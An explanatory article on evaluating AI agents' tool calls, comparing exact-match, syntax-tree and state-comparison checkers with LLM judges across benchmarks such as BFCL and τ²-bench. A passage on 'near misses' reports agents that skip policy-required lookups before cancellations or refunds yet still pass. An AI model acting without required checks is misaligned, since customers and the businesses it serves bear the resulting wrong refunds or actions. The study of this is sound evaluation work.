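# How reliable are LLM judges at checking whether tool calls and outputs are functionally equivalent?

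## Tool calls, references and functional equivalence

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's work. It can check tool calls, the structured requests an AI agent makes to search a database, book a room or send a message. The judge compares the agent's call with a reference call, which the evaluator treats as correct, and decides whether the two do the same thing despite different wording. A program with fixed rules can also make this comparison, but it rejects many correct variants, which is the main reason to use a model instead. How well a judge decides depends on what counts as "the same thing", which needs a careful definition.

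### A hotel search in JSON

A tool is a function that a developer lets a model call. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside systems, a tool's definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments, their types and their defaults in machine-readable form. The definition below describes a small hotel search in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. It resembles a simpler version of the Booking.com functions used in *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 multi-step travel tasks.

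```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "description": "List hotels with a free room in a city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city":     {"type": "string"},
      "check_in": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
      "nights":   {"type": "integer", "default": 1},
      "adults":   {"type": "integer", "default": 1}
    },
    "required": ["city", "check_in"]
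  }
}
```

Suppose a user wants a room in New York for one adult on the night of 12 March 2027. The evaluator has this call on file:

```json
{"name": "search_hotels",
 "arguments": {"city": "New York", "check_in": "2027-03-12", "adults": 1}}
```

The agent sends this one:

```json
{"name": "search_hotels",
 "arguments": {"city": "NYC", "check_in": "2027-03-12"}}
```

The server runs the function and returns a result:

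```json
{"hotels": [
  {"hotel_id": "H204", "name": "Harbor House", "price_usd": 189},
  {"hotel_id": "H377", "name": "Parkside Inn", "price_usd": 214}
]}
```

An error message is also a result. MCP separates protocol errors, where the request is malformed, from execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Clients should pass execution errors back to the model so it can correct the call and retry. An agent may run the right search on its second attempt, and the evaluator must then decide whether to penalize the first.

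A reference is whatever the evaluation treats as correct. It can be a stored call, a single argument value, an output, or the final state of a database, and many papers call it "gold" or "ground truth". *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, combines two kinds of reference. For one retail task, the reference is a single call, which returns a water bottle from a given order and refunds a given credit card, and two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64", which must appear in the agent's messages to the user. The agent may look up anything along the way, because only the change to the database and the two amounts affect the score.

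Evaluators use LLM judges when they can't list every acceptable variant in advance. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, used Amazon's Nova Pro to label each response from the models they trained as correct or incorrect relative to a reference. Some evaluators have no reference and ask the judge to assess a call from the user's request and the schema alone. Others give the judge a whole episode, which is one full run of an agent on one task, with all its messages, tool calls and tool results. A judge's error rate on one of these tasks may not carry over to another.

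### Three strengths of equivalence

A call always runs in some state of the world. For the hotel search, the state is the database of hotels, rooms and bookings. In the notation of Yao and colleagues, slightly simplified,

T(s, a) = (s′, o)

where running call a in state s gives a new state s′ and an output o. Two calls are functionally equivalent when the outputs and the state changes that matter to the task agree.

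Functional equivalence depends on which differences matter. A service that timestamps its replies returns a different output each time, and a call shouldn't fail for that. But leaving something out of the comparison can hide a real error. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the code of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark for tool calls, and found that its checker skips the current directory of the simulated file system. An agent that moves to the wrong folder therefore passes unless a later call exposes the mistake.

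Even with the relevant parts settled, "equivalent" can have three strengths:

1. The calls are the same in every state: T(s, a) = T(s, b) for all s.
2. The calls are the same in this state: T(s₀, a) = T(s₀, b), where s₀ is the state in which the agent acted.
3. The calls are the same for this user's request: run in s₀, they make the same relevant changes and give the user the same relevant information.

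A pair of calls that satisfies the first condition also satisfies the other two, but a pair can satisfy only the second or only the third. In the table, New York has the free rooms listed above unless a row gives different facts.

| The two calls | Every state | This state | This request |
|---|---|---|---|
| `adults: 1` written out, or left to the default | yes | yes | yes |
| "New York" or "NYC", where the tool maps both names to one city | yes | yes | yes |
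| "New York" or "NYC", where the tool matches the text literally | no | no | no |
| New York or Newark, with every hotel in both cities full | no | yes | no |
| All hotels, or only hotels under $200, for a user who wants the cheapest | no | no | yes |

Calls that differ only by an omitted default are the easy case, provided the judge has the schema. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, the number of adults defaults to 1, so a search with `adults=1` is equivalent to one without it. A default in a JSON schema is documentation, though, so the calls are equivalent only if the server's code applies that default.

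Judging whether "NYC" is equivalent to "New York" is hard because it depends on how the tool handles the two strings, not on what they mean in English. Zhong and colleagues count "NY" and "New York" as equivalent, as well as "Narita International Airport" and "Tokyo Narita International Airport". These are sensible guesses about how a travel service treats place names, but the design of ComplexFuncBench keeps anyone from finding out when they are wrong, because once the judge accepts a call, the agent receives the response stored for the reference call, regardless of what the live service would have returned for "NY".

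In the Newark row, both searches return an empty list and change nothing, so they behave the same in this state. But the Newark search would have come back empty however many rooms New York had, so an agent that ran it has no grounds for telling the user that New York is full. An output is informative only if the call would have returned something else had the facts been different. Zhong and colleagues have a rule that treats two calls as equivalent when their responses are identical. Applied on its own, that rule would accept the Newark search. This mistake is most likely with empty lists and generic error messages, since many unrelated calls produce them.

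In the last row, by contrast, the two calls return different results but are still equivalent. This row assumes that the tool also has a price filter. One search returns two hotels and the other returns one, but Harbor House at $189 is the cheapest in both, and the user asked only for the cheapest. If the user had wanted to compare a few options, the same calls would not have been equivalent. A list of synonyms and defaults can't settle a case like this, because the answer depends on the request.

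Each strength of equivalence suits a different test. Fixed rules can sometimes establish that two calls agree in every state, as with the default. Running both calls tests whether they agree in this state. Evaluators usually care whether the calls agree for this request, and checking that requires a person or model to interpret what the user wanted.

Benchmark builders often avoid the difficulty by removing the alternatives. A location search for New York City on Booking.com can return several IDs, for downtown, the airports and various attractions. ComplexFuncBench's annotators kept one and deleted the rest, and they also removed tools whose functions overlapped. Yao and colleagues rewrote each user's instructions until only one final database was possible, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to look for remaining ambiguities. Greenstein and colleagues had a model remove any additional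 tool that could plausibly have answered the request by itself. These changes make scoring cleaner, but the resulting test cases are probably easier for a judge than the logs of a deployed agent, where the alternatives are still present.

### Calls that read and calls that write

Running both calls and comparing the results is a good test for a hotel search but a bad one for a booking. A read call returns information without changing the state, while a write call changes it, for example by booking, paying, cancelling or sending. If an evaluator runs the reference booking and then the agent's booking against a live service, the user ends up with two rooms and two charges. The comparison is also unfair because the second call starts from the state that the first one left. If only one room is free, the first booking succeeds and an identical second booking fails.

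A simulator solves this if the evaluator can copy its state. The evaluator runs the reference calls on one copy and the agent's calls on another, and a program then compares the resulting states. BFCL does this with eight simulated services. The evaluator can't copy the state of a real airline or bank system, so a judge has to predict the effect of a write call from its text.

The order of writes matters. For example, a user might hold the last room in a hotel for 12 March and want to exchange the one-night booking for a two-night booking. The agent has to cancel the old booking first to free the room, because the hotel is full and a new booking would fail. Reads, such as two searches, can run in either order as long as no write comes between them.

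An agent may also make the same call twice, perhaps after a timeout. This is harmless if the write is idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. Cancelling a particular reservation is idempotent because the reservation stays cancelled. Booking a room is not, so a second call may cost the user several hundred dollars. The text of the call alone is not enough to tell whether repeating it is harmless.

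Kovalenko and Redchych answered these questions by experiment for the 128 functions in BFCL's multi-turn tasks. They ran the functions from many sampled states, recorded the state before and after each call, and then repeated the call. They counted a function as a write if any successful call changed the state. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes were not idempotent. Deleting a file, retweeting a post and cancelling an order all tested as idempotent, because the second attempt fails without changing the state, but copying a file did not. Because they tested only a sample of states, they treat these results as evidence of idempotence, not proof. None of the 128 function descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays, so a judge given only the descriptions has to infer it.

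The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes hints with which a server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints is not read-only, may be destructive and is unsafe to repeat. Many servers provide no hints. A server can also mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so clients must distrust a server's hints unless they have another reason to trust the server. An evaluator who plans to rerun calls to compare them should be at least as careful.

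### When an argument is itself a program

Some tools accept code. If the agent has a tool that runs Python scripts instead of the hotel search, the reference call and the agent's call may contain quite different scripts that filter the same list of hotels. No program can decide, for every such pair, whether the two scripts behave alike. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

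No algorithm can always tell whether two scripts are equivalent, because it could then also tell whether any program eventually finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Suppose script A prints the list of hotels, and script B runs any program P, discards its output, and then prints the same list. The two scripts behave the same exactly when P finishes, so a checker that could always tell whether they are equivalent could also tell whether P finishes.

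The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every pair of scripts, but not one that is right about nearly all the pairs that agents write in practice. It also concerns behaviour in general, so an evaluator can still compare two scripts in one particular state by running both in a sandbox with a time limit and comparing the results. The theorem also applies to LLM judges, since they are programs, so no future model will be an infallible judge of arbitrary code. A designer can still choose which kind of error to avoid. For example, a checker that accepts only scripts identical to the reference will never accept one that behaves differently, but it will reject many equivalent scripts.

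### Counting a judge's mistakes

LLM judges are usually checked against human labels, which take a long time to produce. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the complete traces of 496 benchmark tasks, which took 89 hours in total, or about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%. That figure combines benchmarks that score by fixed rules with benchmarks that use LLM judges, and it counts both tasks that were wrongly passed and tasks that were wrongly failed.

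A false rejection occurs when the judge rejects something correct, and a false acceptance occurs when it accepts something wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues call these false negatives and false positives, respectively. Those names are common but confusing, because authors who are trying to detect errors count an error as the "positive" and so swap the two.

Take an invented judge that grades 100 hotel searches, of which human labellers consider 80 correct and 20 wrong:

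| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, according to humans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong, according to humans | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The judge makes 4 false rejections and 5 false acceptances. Its sensitivity, the share of correct calls that it accepts, is 76/80 = 95%. Its specificity, the share of wrong calls that it rejects, is 15/20 = 75%. The two error counts are similar, but the false acceptances come from only 20 wrong calls, so the judge accepts a quarter of the bad searches.

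Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and humans give the same verdict, here (76 + 15)/100 = 91%. Papers often report only this number. For example, *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement between GPT-4.1 and human annotation on 30 pairs of agent actions, labelled for functional equivalence. That is 29 of 30 pairs, and with such a small sample a 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

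Raw agreement also flatters lazy judges. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the humans on 80 of the 100 searches without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted and rejected searches at random in the same proportions. The humans accept 80% of the searches and the judge accepts 81%, so pₑ = 0.80 × 0.81 + 0.20 × 0.19 = 0.686. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.686)/(1 − 0.686), or about 0.71. The judge that accepts everything gets 0, and a perfect judge gets 1. Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the items belong to one class.

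Kappa can fall much faster than raw agreement. Kovalenko and Redchych had two people and two language models independently label which of the 49 write functions were destructive. One pair of annotators agreed on 45 functions (92%), with a kappa of 0.81. Another pair agreed on 40 (82%), with a kappa of 0.61. Kappa fell about twice as much as raw agreement because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here was slightly more than half of the functions.

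Some judges return a score instead of a verdict, and the evaluator then picks a cut-off. AUROC measures such a judge without fixing the cut-off. It is the probability that a random correct item scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct calls score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong calls score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct call scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. Even a judge with a high AUROC can accept many wrong items or reject many correct ones if the cut-off is badly chosen.

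### What each mistake costs

The hypothetical judge above makes nine mistakes in 100 verdicts, but they nearly cancel out, so it accepts 81 searches when 80 are correct. When the same judge grades a weaker agent, with only 20 correct searches in 100, it accepts 19 of those and 20 of the 80 wrong ones. The agent scores 39%, almost double its true 20%, because the judge's specificity is as weak as before and there are now four times as many wrong calls.

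Developers are also more likely to notice false rejections than false acceptances, because they read failures but rarely reread passes. When a judge rejects "NYC", somebody opens the trace, sees that nothing went wrong and loses perhaps ten minutes. If the judge's verdict serves as the reward in training, a false rejection pushes the agent towards copying the wording of the reference, which is a minor problem, while a false acceptance reinforces the wrong action.

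How much that matters depends on the call. A user who receives a list of hotels in Newark will probably notice before paying, but may not discover a wrong booking that passed every test until they arrive at the hotel. Kovalenko and Redchych allowed for this when labelling functions, and counted a function as destructive if any of the four annotators thought so. They accepted flagging some harmless functions in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. The opposite preference can be reasonable for a leaderboard of hotel searches, because marking an agent down for writing "NYC" adds noise to the ranking without protecting anyone.

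## Checks by fixed rules and the correct calls they reject

Some rule-based checkers compare the text of the two calls, by exact match or by syntax tree. Others run the calls and compare the responses or the final state of the database. All of them reject some correct work and can also pass wrong work.

### Exact match

The crudest checker compares two calls character by character. It rejects a call for an extra space or a different argument order, even though neither changes the meaning in JSON. Evaluators therefore usually parse both calls and compare the resulting objects. Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) do this for 729 chatbot requests in *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing*. Their program checks whether the output parses as JSON, then whether it names the right functions and arguments, and finally whether every value exactly matches the reference.

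The agent's hotel search from the previous section fails this test for two reasons. "NYC" does not match "New York", and `adults` is missing. Song and colleagues prevent some false rejections by putting a placeholder in the reference wherever an argument is free text or depends on the result of an earlier call. The program skips those values, so a message with entirely the wrong content also passes.

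Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the same outputs. Across models, its scores and the exact-match scores correlated at 0.934, so the two methods ranked the models in mostly the same order. But the scores themselves differed greatly. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, scored 0.245 by exact match and 0.583 from the judge. Neither score comes from human grading, so the gap could come from correct calls that exact match rejected or from wrong calls that the judge accepted. Exact match may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a poor measure of how often an agent succeeds.

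### Syntax-tree matching and lists of permitted values

BFCL parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, with the function at the root, a branch for each argument and the value at the end of the branch. The checker compares function names, argument names, types and values without running anything. According to the leaderboard's own paper, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the method scales easily to thousands of functions. The main improvement on exact match is that the reference gives a list of permitted values for each argument. For the hotel search it might look like this:

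```json
{"search_hotels": {
  "city":     ["New York", "NYC", "New York City"],
  "check_in": ["2027-03-12"],
  "adults":   [1]
}}
```

The agent's "NYC" now passes if the annotator thought to include it. The whole call still fails, because the checker requires every argument listed in the reference and doesn't look up defaults for missing ones.

Separate lists also can't express that two values belong together. Suppose the user would accept either one night from 12 March or two nights from 11 March. Lists that allow both dates and both lengths of stay also allow one night from 11 March, which the user didn't ask for.

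Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the faults in BFCL's checker in *Switchcraft*, which describes a system that sends each tool-calling request to the cheapest model likely to get it right. To train the system, they needed correct-or-wrong labels for a very large number of calls, and they studied the ones that the checker rejected. The table gives an example of each kind of fault they found.

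| Fault | The model's call | The reference |
|---|---|---|
| Order of a list | keywords "haunted house", "mystery" | the same keywords in reverse order |
| Omitted default | `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0`, where the description gives 0 as the default page |
| Spelling of a value | "15 June" | "15th June" |
| Nested object | login details for two services | identical |
| List of lists | three lists of numbers to compare | identical |

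Identical calls fail in the last two rows because of bugs in the checker. It has no entry for the JSON type "object", so it stops with an error and marks the call wrong. It also treats any list of lists as a list of alternatives, so a model that correctly supplies all three lists of numbers fails because the checker accepts only one of them.

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a new checker and used it to rescore the outputs of one model, GPT-5.3-chat. Replacing BFCL's checker with the new one raised the model's measured accuracy from 84.1% to 86.7% on BFCL's own single-turn tasks, and from 17.4% to 82.3% on xLAM-60K, a set of 60,000 tasks from Salesforce. Across 155,611 entries in five datasets, the new checker accepted 79,446 calls that BFCL's rejected, and rejected 470 that BFCL's accepted. Agarwal and colleagues call these false negatives and false positives, but they are disagreements between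 two programs, and people reviewed only a sample of them. The results still suggest that BFCL's checker is reasonably accurate on the data its developers wrote it for, but unsafe to use on other data without testing.

The repairs also carry risks. The new checker ignores the order of simple lists, which is right for search keywords but would be wrong for the stops on a journey. It also accepts a time with no time zone as equal to the same time marked UTC, which is correct only if the tool treats unmarked times as UTC. If two strings still differ after the checker standardizes capitals, spaces and punctuation, it compares them with a small language model and accepts them above a similarity of 0.85. It does this only if the reference contains a space, which excludes most codes and account numbers.

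*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 109 conversations written by people, goes further with soft matching. Function names, argument names and numbers still have to match exactly, but each string value gets a score from AlignScore, a small trained model that measures how well one text supports another. A paraphrased meeting title can get most of the credit, but a wrong value such as "Newark" may get some too, and readers can no longer tell from an average of partial scores what share of calls was right. For a chain of calls, *CONFETTI* multiplies the scores, so two calls at 0.9 give 0.81, whether both contain harmless paraphrases or real mistakes.

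Better string matching can't help when the reference is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 of CONFETTI's 506 references, or 14%. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account and the reference gave the number of the checking account. GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries and a person decided on each, but nobody reviewed the entries it didn't flag, so some errors probably remain. Agarwal and colleagues also edited 86 requests, nearly all because the user had named a date without a year and the reference included a specific year.

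### Comparing the responses of two executed calls

If the tools are safe to run, a checker can run both calls and compare the results. One item on the documentation page *BFCL* asks for the probability of exactly 5 successes in 20 trials, each with a 0.6 chance of success. The checker runs the reference call and requires an exactly matching result. A model could get the same probability by counting failures instead, asking for exactly 15 successes in 20 trials with a 0.4 chance each. Syntax-tree matching would reject that call, but an exact comparison of results would accept it unless rounding made them differ in the last decimal place.

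BFCL's multi-turn tasks run in simulated services. A turn passes if the final state matches the state after the reference calls, and if every response to a reference call also appears among the responses to the agent's calls. The checker never compares the intermediate calls, so an agent can make a mistake, read the error message, try again and still pass. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on these tasks and found that, depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call. A checker that required the reference sequence would have rejected many of these turns.

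The rule about responses also causes false rejections, because the same information can arrive in a different form. In *Forethought*, Bhat, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) reviewed BFCL failures by hand and describe one in which a user wanted to find a recent support ticket. The reference fetches ticket number 1, while the agent fetched all of the user's tickets, including that one. The agent failed because the list it got back was not equal to the single ticket, even though the user would have learned the same thing either way.

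Bhat and colleagues probably misdiagnosed another rejected run. They blame the agent's extra call to check its login status before posting a tweet, but under the rule above, an extra read can't fail a turn. A small difference in the text of the tweet is the more likely cause.

Comparing responses also has the weakness that the Newark search showed. BFCL reduces this risk in its multi-turn tasks by also checking the state, but that check can't distinguish between two searches that both find nothing, because neither changes the state.

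### State comparison in τ²-bench

State comparison checks only the final state that the calls produce. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) illustrates the advantage with a fuel tank. If the reference adds 20 units of fuel in one call, an agent that adds 10 twice ends with the same amount of fuel, but a strict comparison of calls fails it. An agent that adds 20 and then another 10 has made the reference call but ends in the wrong state. Comparing final states correctly passes the first agent and fails the second.

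τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scores its customer-service episodes mainly in this way. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents on the benchmark, lists five checks, each worth 0 or 1:

- **Database:** the program replays the reference actions on a fresh copy and compares the resulting database with the agent's.
- **Communication:** the agent's replies contain every required piece of text, such as a confirmation number.
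- **Actions:** the agent called the required write tools with the correct arguments.
- **Environment:** the user's device ends in the expected state, for example with mobile data switched on.
- **Natural-language assertions:** statements such as "the agent confirmed the refund" are true of the episode.

Each task uses some of these checks, and the score is their product:

R = ∏ r_c, for every check c that the task uses

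The check scores are multiplied, so one zero fails the whole episode. This prevents a polite reply from making up for a wrong booking, but each added check is another chance for a false rejection. The original τ-bench used only the first two checks.

The mix of checks depends on the release. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compared the code of two versions. In the October 2025 version, retail and airline tasks used the database and communication checks. Since version 1.0.0 (March 2026), airline tasks still use those checks, but 112 of the 114 retail tasks combine the database check with natural-language assertions judged by an LLM. Only 40 of those 112 tasks contain any assertions. Current retail scores therefore depend partly on an LLM judge and aren't comparable with scores from 2025.

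State comparison works only if the task has one correct final state. Many checkers reduce the database to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever any of the data changes. This is quick, but an extra comma in a free-text note then fails the check just as a wrong flight does. The communication check only looks for a required string, such as an amount, so "I can't refund the 54.04" passes just as a confirmation of the refund would.

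### What human reviewers found

The main audit of these checkers is the 496-task review by Vaghasiya and colleagues. It covers two benchmarks that score mainly by rules and two that use LLM judges:

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Disagreements | False rejections / false acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Syntax tree and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) | not given |
| τ²-bench retail | Database and natural-language assertions | 112 | 11 (9.8%) | 8 / 3 |
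| MCP-Atlas | Judge checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) | not given |
| LiveMCPBench | Judge assesses the episode | 95 | 29 (30.5%) | not given |

The official verdict was wrong on 51 of 312 tasks (16%) across the two mainly rule-scored benchmarks and on 41 of 184 (22%) across the two judge-scored ones. This doesn't show that rules are more accurate than judges, because the tasks differ and τ²-bench also used a different agent. The error rates of the two benchmarks within each group also differ by more than the groups' averages do.

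Vaghasiya and colleagues looked more closely at 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks. The checker failed 25 of them, 20 because the final state differed from the reference and 5 because the model gave an empty response. Some of the state differences were real failures, such as a missing action. Others were false rejections caused by punctuation, by fields unrelated to the request, or by a run that ended before the agent could correct itself. Most of BFCL's 40 errors are therefore probably false rejections, but the paper doesn't give the number.

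A wrong reference answer caused one false rejection in τ²-bench. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations and asked what the *other* upcoming flights cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and correctly answered $708. All five expected actions and the final database matched, but the episode failed because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the flights the customer was cancelling. The paper lists this case under retail, although it clearly comes from the airline tasks, so the count of eight may not be all retail cases.

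In one of the three false acceptances, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The episode passed because the database stayed unchanged, so the reference must also have left it unchanged. That reference would be correct if the shop's policy ruled out the return, but a state comparison can't distinguish an agent that refused for a good reason from one that gave up.

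In the two judge-scored benchmarks, the judges instead sometimes credit work the agent never did, or grade the final answer without checking how the agent reached it. Each time LiveMCPBench's default scorer runs, a model also writes new grading criteria for each task. Over 23 complete runs of the same set-up, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent ran afresh each time too, so the judge accounts for only part of that spread.

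Bhat and colleagues report larger corrections for BFCL v4. After human review, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 77.0% to 85.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 62.0% to 73.0%. Many of the rejected runs included steps missing from the reference. In one, the user asked for a flight from Los Angeles to New York, and the agent looked up the airport codes and logged in before booking. In the reference, the codes and the login were assumed.

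This is weak evidence on how often the checker errs. The reviewers examined only failures, so their corrections could only raise scores, and any false acceptances remained. The paper doesn't claim that the reviewers were independent of the people who built Forethought, the system under test. The corrections raised scores more with Forethought (14.5 to 26 points) than for models on their own (5 to 18.5 points), which moved Haiku with Forethought from behind Opus 4.7 to ahead of it. Bhat and colleagues sensibly treat the uncorrected scores as their main result. Their paper shares three authors with the audit and reports the same 89 hours of review, so it shouldn't count as a separate audit.

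### Episodes that pass by luck

A read call doesn't change the database, so comparing final states can't show whether an agent looked something up before acting. Suppose an airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they booked this morning. An agent that cancels without checking the booking date reaches the correct final state if the customer is honest, but gives an undeserved refund if the customer is lying.

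In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used an LLM to turn the airline's written policy into small programs, each of which looks up the facts a particular write call depends on. For every write call in an episode, they ran the matching program to identify those facts, then searched earlier in the episode for a read call that had supplied them. If there was none but the final state was correct, they counted a near miss.

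Six models each ran four times on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. Near misses, in which a model skipped a check but happened to do no harm, occurred in 8% to 17% of the episodes that contained a write call. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a later study of the same benchmark, incorrectly reports this figure as a share of write calls and incorrectly describes the near misses as policy violations.

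The exact rate of near misses depends on the search code and on the tools given to the agents. In the study by Rabinovich and colleagues, one author labeled about 400 episodes by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found exactly the same near misses as the author, in about 7% of episodes. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% to 20%, and most of those were false alarms. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status. The researchers had added a tool for this check, although they also gave agents credit for finding the same information another way.

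*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual calls and found that, for a plain agent, 25.4% of the write calls in passing airline episodes and 47.6% of those in retail lacked a required check. Whether such episodes are false acceptances depends on what the score is meant to measure. The outcome was right for that state of the database, but the agent would have done the same thing in a state where that outcome was wrong. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) makes a similar point about procedural rules in general, which an airline agent can break and still score a perfect 1.0.

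### The case for rules

Rules always give the same verdict on the same input, and they cost almost nothing to run. Agarwal and colleagues labelled well over a million outputs from eight models, mostly with their syntax-tree checker, and could rescore them whenever they fixed a fault. They had also tried a strong LLM as the judge but dropped it because it was expensive, its verdicts varied, and it often passed calls with subtly wrong argument values.

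Fixed rules give repeatable verdicts, but those verdicts can still be biased. If a rule wrongly rejects calls that omit default values, a model that habitually omits them will lose the point every time, and adding more tasks won't average out the error. But a developer can trace such an error to a line of code and correct it, as Agarwal and colleagues did with the missing "object" type. Finding out why an LLM judge accepted a wrong date is much harder.

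Better rules can remove many false rejections without making a checker lenient. In Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark, Tool-Veritas, the checker tests only the facts that matter to the request, such as whether a calendar event exists, instead of comparing the whole state. A judge can then fail an episode on matters such as tone, but can't pass one that failed the factual tests. Across 420 episodes, the verdict matched the experts' on 401, or 95.5%. The checker accepted 346 of the 365 episodes that the experts passed and none of the 55 that they failed. With only 55 failures, the true rate of false acceptance could still be around 5%, and the checker's designers also wrote the tasks.

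Repairing the references takes more work. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that τ³-bench, the benchmark's next release, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven where the paper had found an ambiguous policy. The maintainers edited the user's instructions or the reference actions but did not change the policies. Two tasks that depend on the same policy clause now have opposite correct answers, with a workaround allowed in one and refused in the other.

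All of these repairs require a reference. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* points out that deployed services usually have no complete record of the correct outcome. For example, an airline grading yesterday's conversations has the logs and the policy, but no reference database to compare them with.

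## How a judge compares a predicted call with a reference call

Most evaluators use fixed rules to check function names and argument types, and ask an LLM judge only whether differing argument values are equivalent. They pair each of the agent's calls with a reference call, remove malformed calls, show the judge the pairs that still differ, and read a yes or no from its reply.

### A hotel search in ComplexEval

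ComplexEval, the scoring program Zhong and colleagues wrote for ComplexFuncBench, follows this full procedure. Tasks in the benchmark need about five calls on average, and an agent can make several in one step.

Suppose the user who wants a room in New York on 12 March also wants one in Boston the next night. The agent sends two searches together:

```json
[
  {"name": "search_hotels",
   "arguments": {"city": "Boston", "check_in": "2027-03-13"}},
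  {"name": "search_hotels",
   "arguments": {"city": "NYC", "check_in": "2027-03-12"}}
]
```

The reference has the two searches in the opposite order, and words one of them differently:

```json
[
  {"name": "search_hotels",
   "arguments": {"city": "New York", "check_in": "2027-03-12", "adults": 1}},
  {"name": "search_hotels",
   "arguments": {"city": "Boston", "check_in": "2027-03-13"}}
]
```

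ComplexEval first checks the format of the agent's calls. The function must be on the list of available tools, every required argument must be present, and each value must have the right type. Both searches pass. If the agent had left out the check-in date, it would have received a specific error message and could have tried again.

The program then decides which call to compare with which. It writes each call's name and arguments as one string, and a small model turns the string into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how alike the calls are. For the hotel searches, the similarities might look like this (the numbers are invented):

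| | Reference: New York | Reference: Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: Boston | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Agent: NYC | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing Boston with Boston and NYC with New York gives a total of 1.89, while the opposite pairing gives 1.69. Ten predicted calls and ten reference calls can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, and the algorithm finds the best one without listing them all.

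ComplexEval fixes all the pairs before it tests any for equivalence, so one wrong pairing can cause two correct calls to fail. The risk is probably highest for calls to the same function with long, nearly identical arguments. Some values in the benchmark are almost 600 characters long, and changing one date in a string of that length may barely change the embedding.

Each pair then goes through up to three tests:

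1. **Exact match.** The Boston searches are identical, so they pass.
2. **Response match.** If the service returns the same list for "NYC" as for "New York", that pair passes too, and no judge is needed.
3. **LLM match.** If the responses differ, perhaps because somebody booked a room between the two searches, GPT-4o receives the function descriptions, the conversation so far and both calls. It returns a true-or-false field called `is_equal`, followed by a reason.

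GPT-4o should accept the New York pair, because its instructions allow both differences.

The response match gets less useful as a benchmark ages. ComplexFuncBench's travel dates fall in late 2024. If an evaluator runs both calls on a live service today, the service may return the same past-date error for both, and a simple comparison of the responses would then accept almost any pair of calls.

### When the verdict changes the rest of the episode

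In ComplexEval, the judge's verdict also determines what the agent sees next. If the judge accepts a call, the agent gets the stored response to the reference call; otherwise it gets a fixed error message, even if the real service would have answered the call.

A false rejection can therefore affect more than the score for one call. An agent that gets an error for "NYC" may recover by trying "New York", because unmatched reference calls stay on the list when the next step's calls are added. It may instead change a different argument that was right, or give up. Zhong and colleagues found that 21.0% of GPT-4o's errors and 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were cases where the agent stopped before making all the necessary calls. They don't report how many of these cases followed an error message for a correct call.

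Agents that take more steps than the reference face the same problem. The reference is the shortest path the annotators found, averaging 3.26 steps, so an extra search has no reference call to match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 4.47 steps. Some of its extra steps were surely mistakes or retries, but an agent that repeats a lookup as a precaution also gets an error.

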